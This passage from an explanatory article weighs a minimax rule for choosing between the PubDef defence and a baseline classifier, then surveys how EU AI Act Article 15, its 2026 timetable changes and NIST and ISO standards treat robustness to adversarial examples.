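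Using minimax only when the estimates disagree is a compromise. A strict Bayesian would average over the uncertainty and choose the classifier with the lower expected loss. The argument for the compromise is that nobody has good data on how often white-box attacks happen, and wrongly choosing PubDef can lower accuracy by 58 points, while wrongly choosing the baseline lowers it by at most 20.

### What laws and standards require

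The EU's AI Act doesn't specify which of these rules to use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs, and include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article prescribes no perturbation budget, attack, minimum score or method of ranking classifiers. It leaves measurement to benchmarks, which the Commission must encourage others to develop.

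Article 15 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the provider, the company that supplies the system, must comply with it. An ordinary spam filter would probably not be covered, but a classifier used in recruitment, credit scoring or a medical device could be.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the article's robustness requirement as covering unintended errors and faults, and its cybersecurity requirement as covering adversarial examples. Siedel and colleagues think adversarial robustness falls under both requirements. On either view, a provider has to consider both accidents and attacks, so a single score for robustness to attack wouldn't be enough.

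Nolte and colleagues also note that the law applies to whole systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. This could help a provider that wants to use PubDef, because query limits and protection of the weights are part of the system. But the requirement to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle could make PubDef harder to justify, since a new kind of public model might weaken it after release. A provider can't determine from either point what accuracy under attack would be acceptable.

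Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If the Commission accepts a standard, providers who follow it can presume they comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked for standards on robustness and cybersecurity by April 2025, but they were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for changing the timetable.

Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed even if the standards are still missing, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

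The European Union's new regulation adds another way to comply with Article 15 without changing the article's wording. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in that law.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, can help a company write its threat model, but it isn't a rule for choosing a classifier. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, includes an overview of methods and a part on formal verification. These methods measure a classifier, but they don't determine how to weigh a better worst-case result against a better black-box one.
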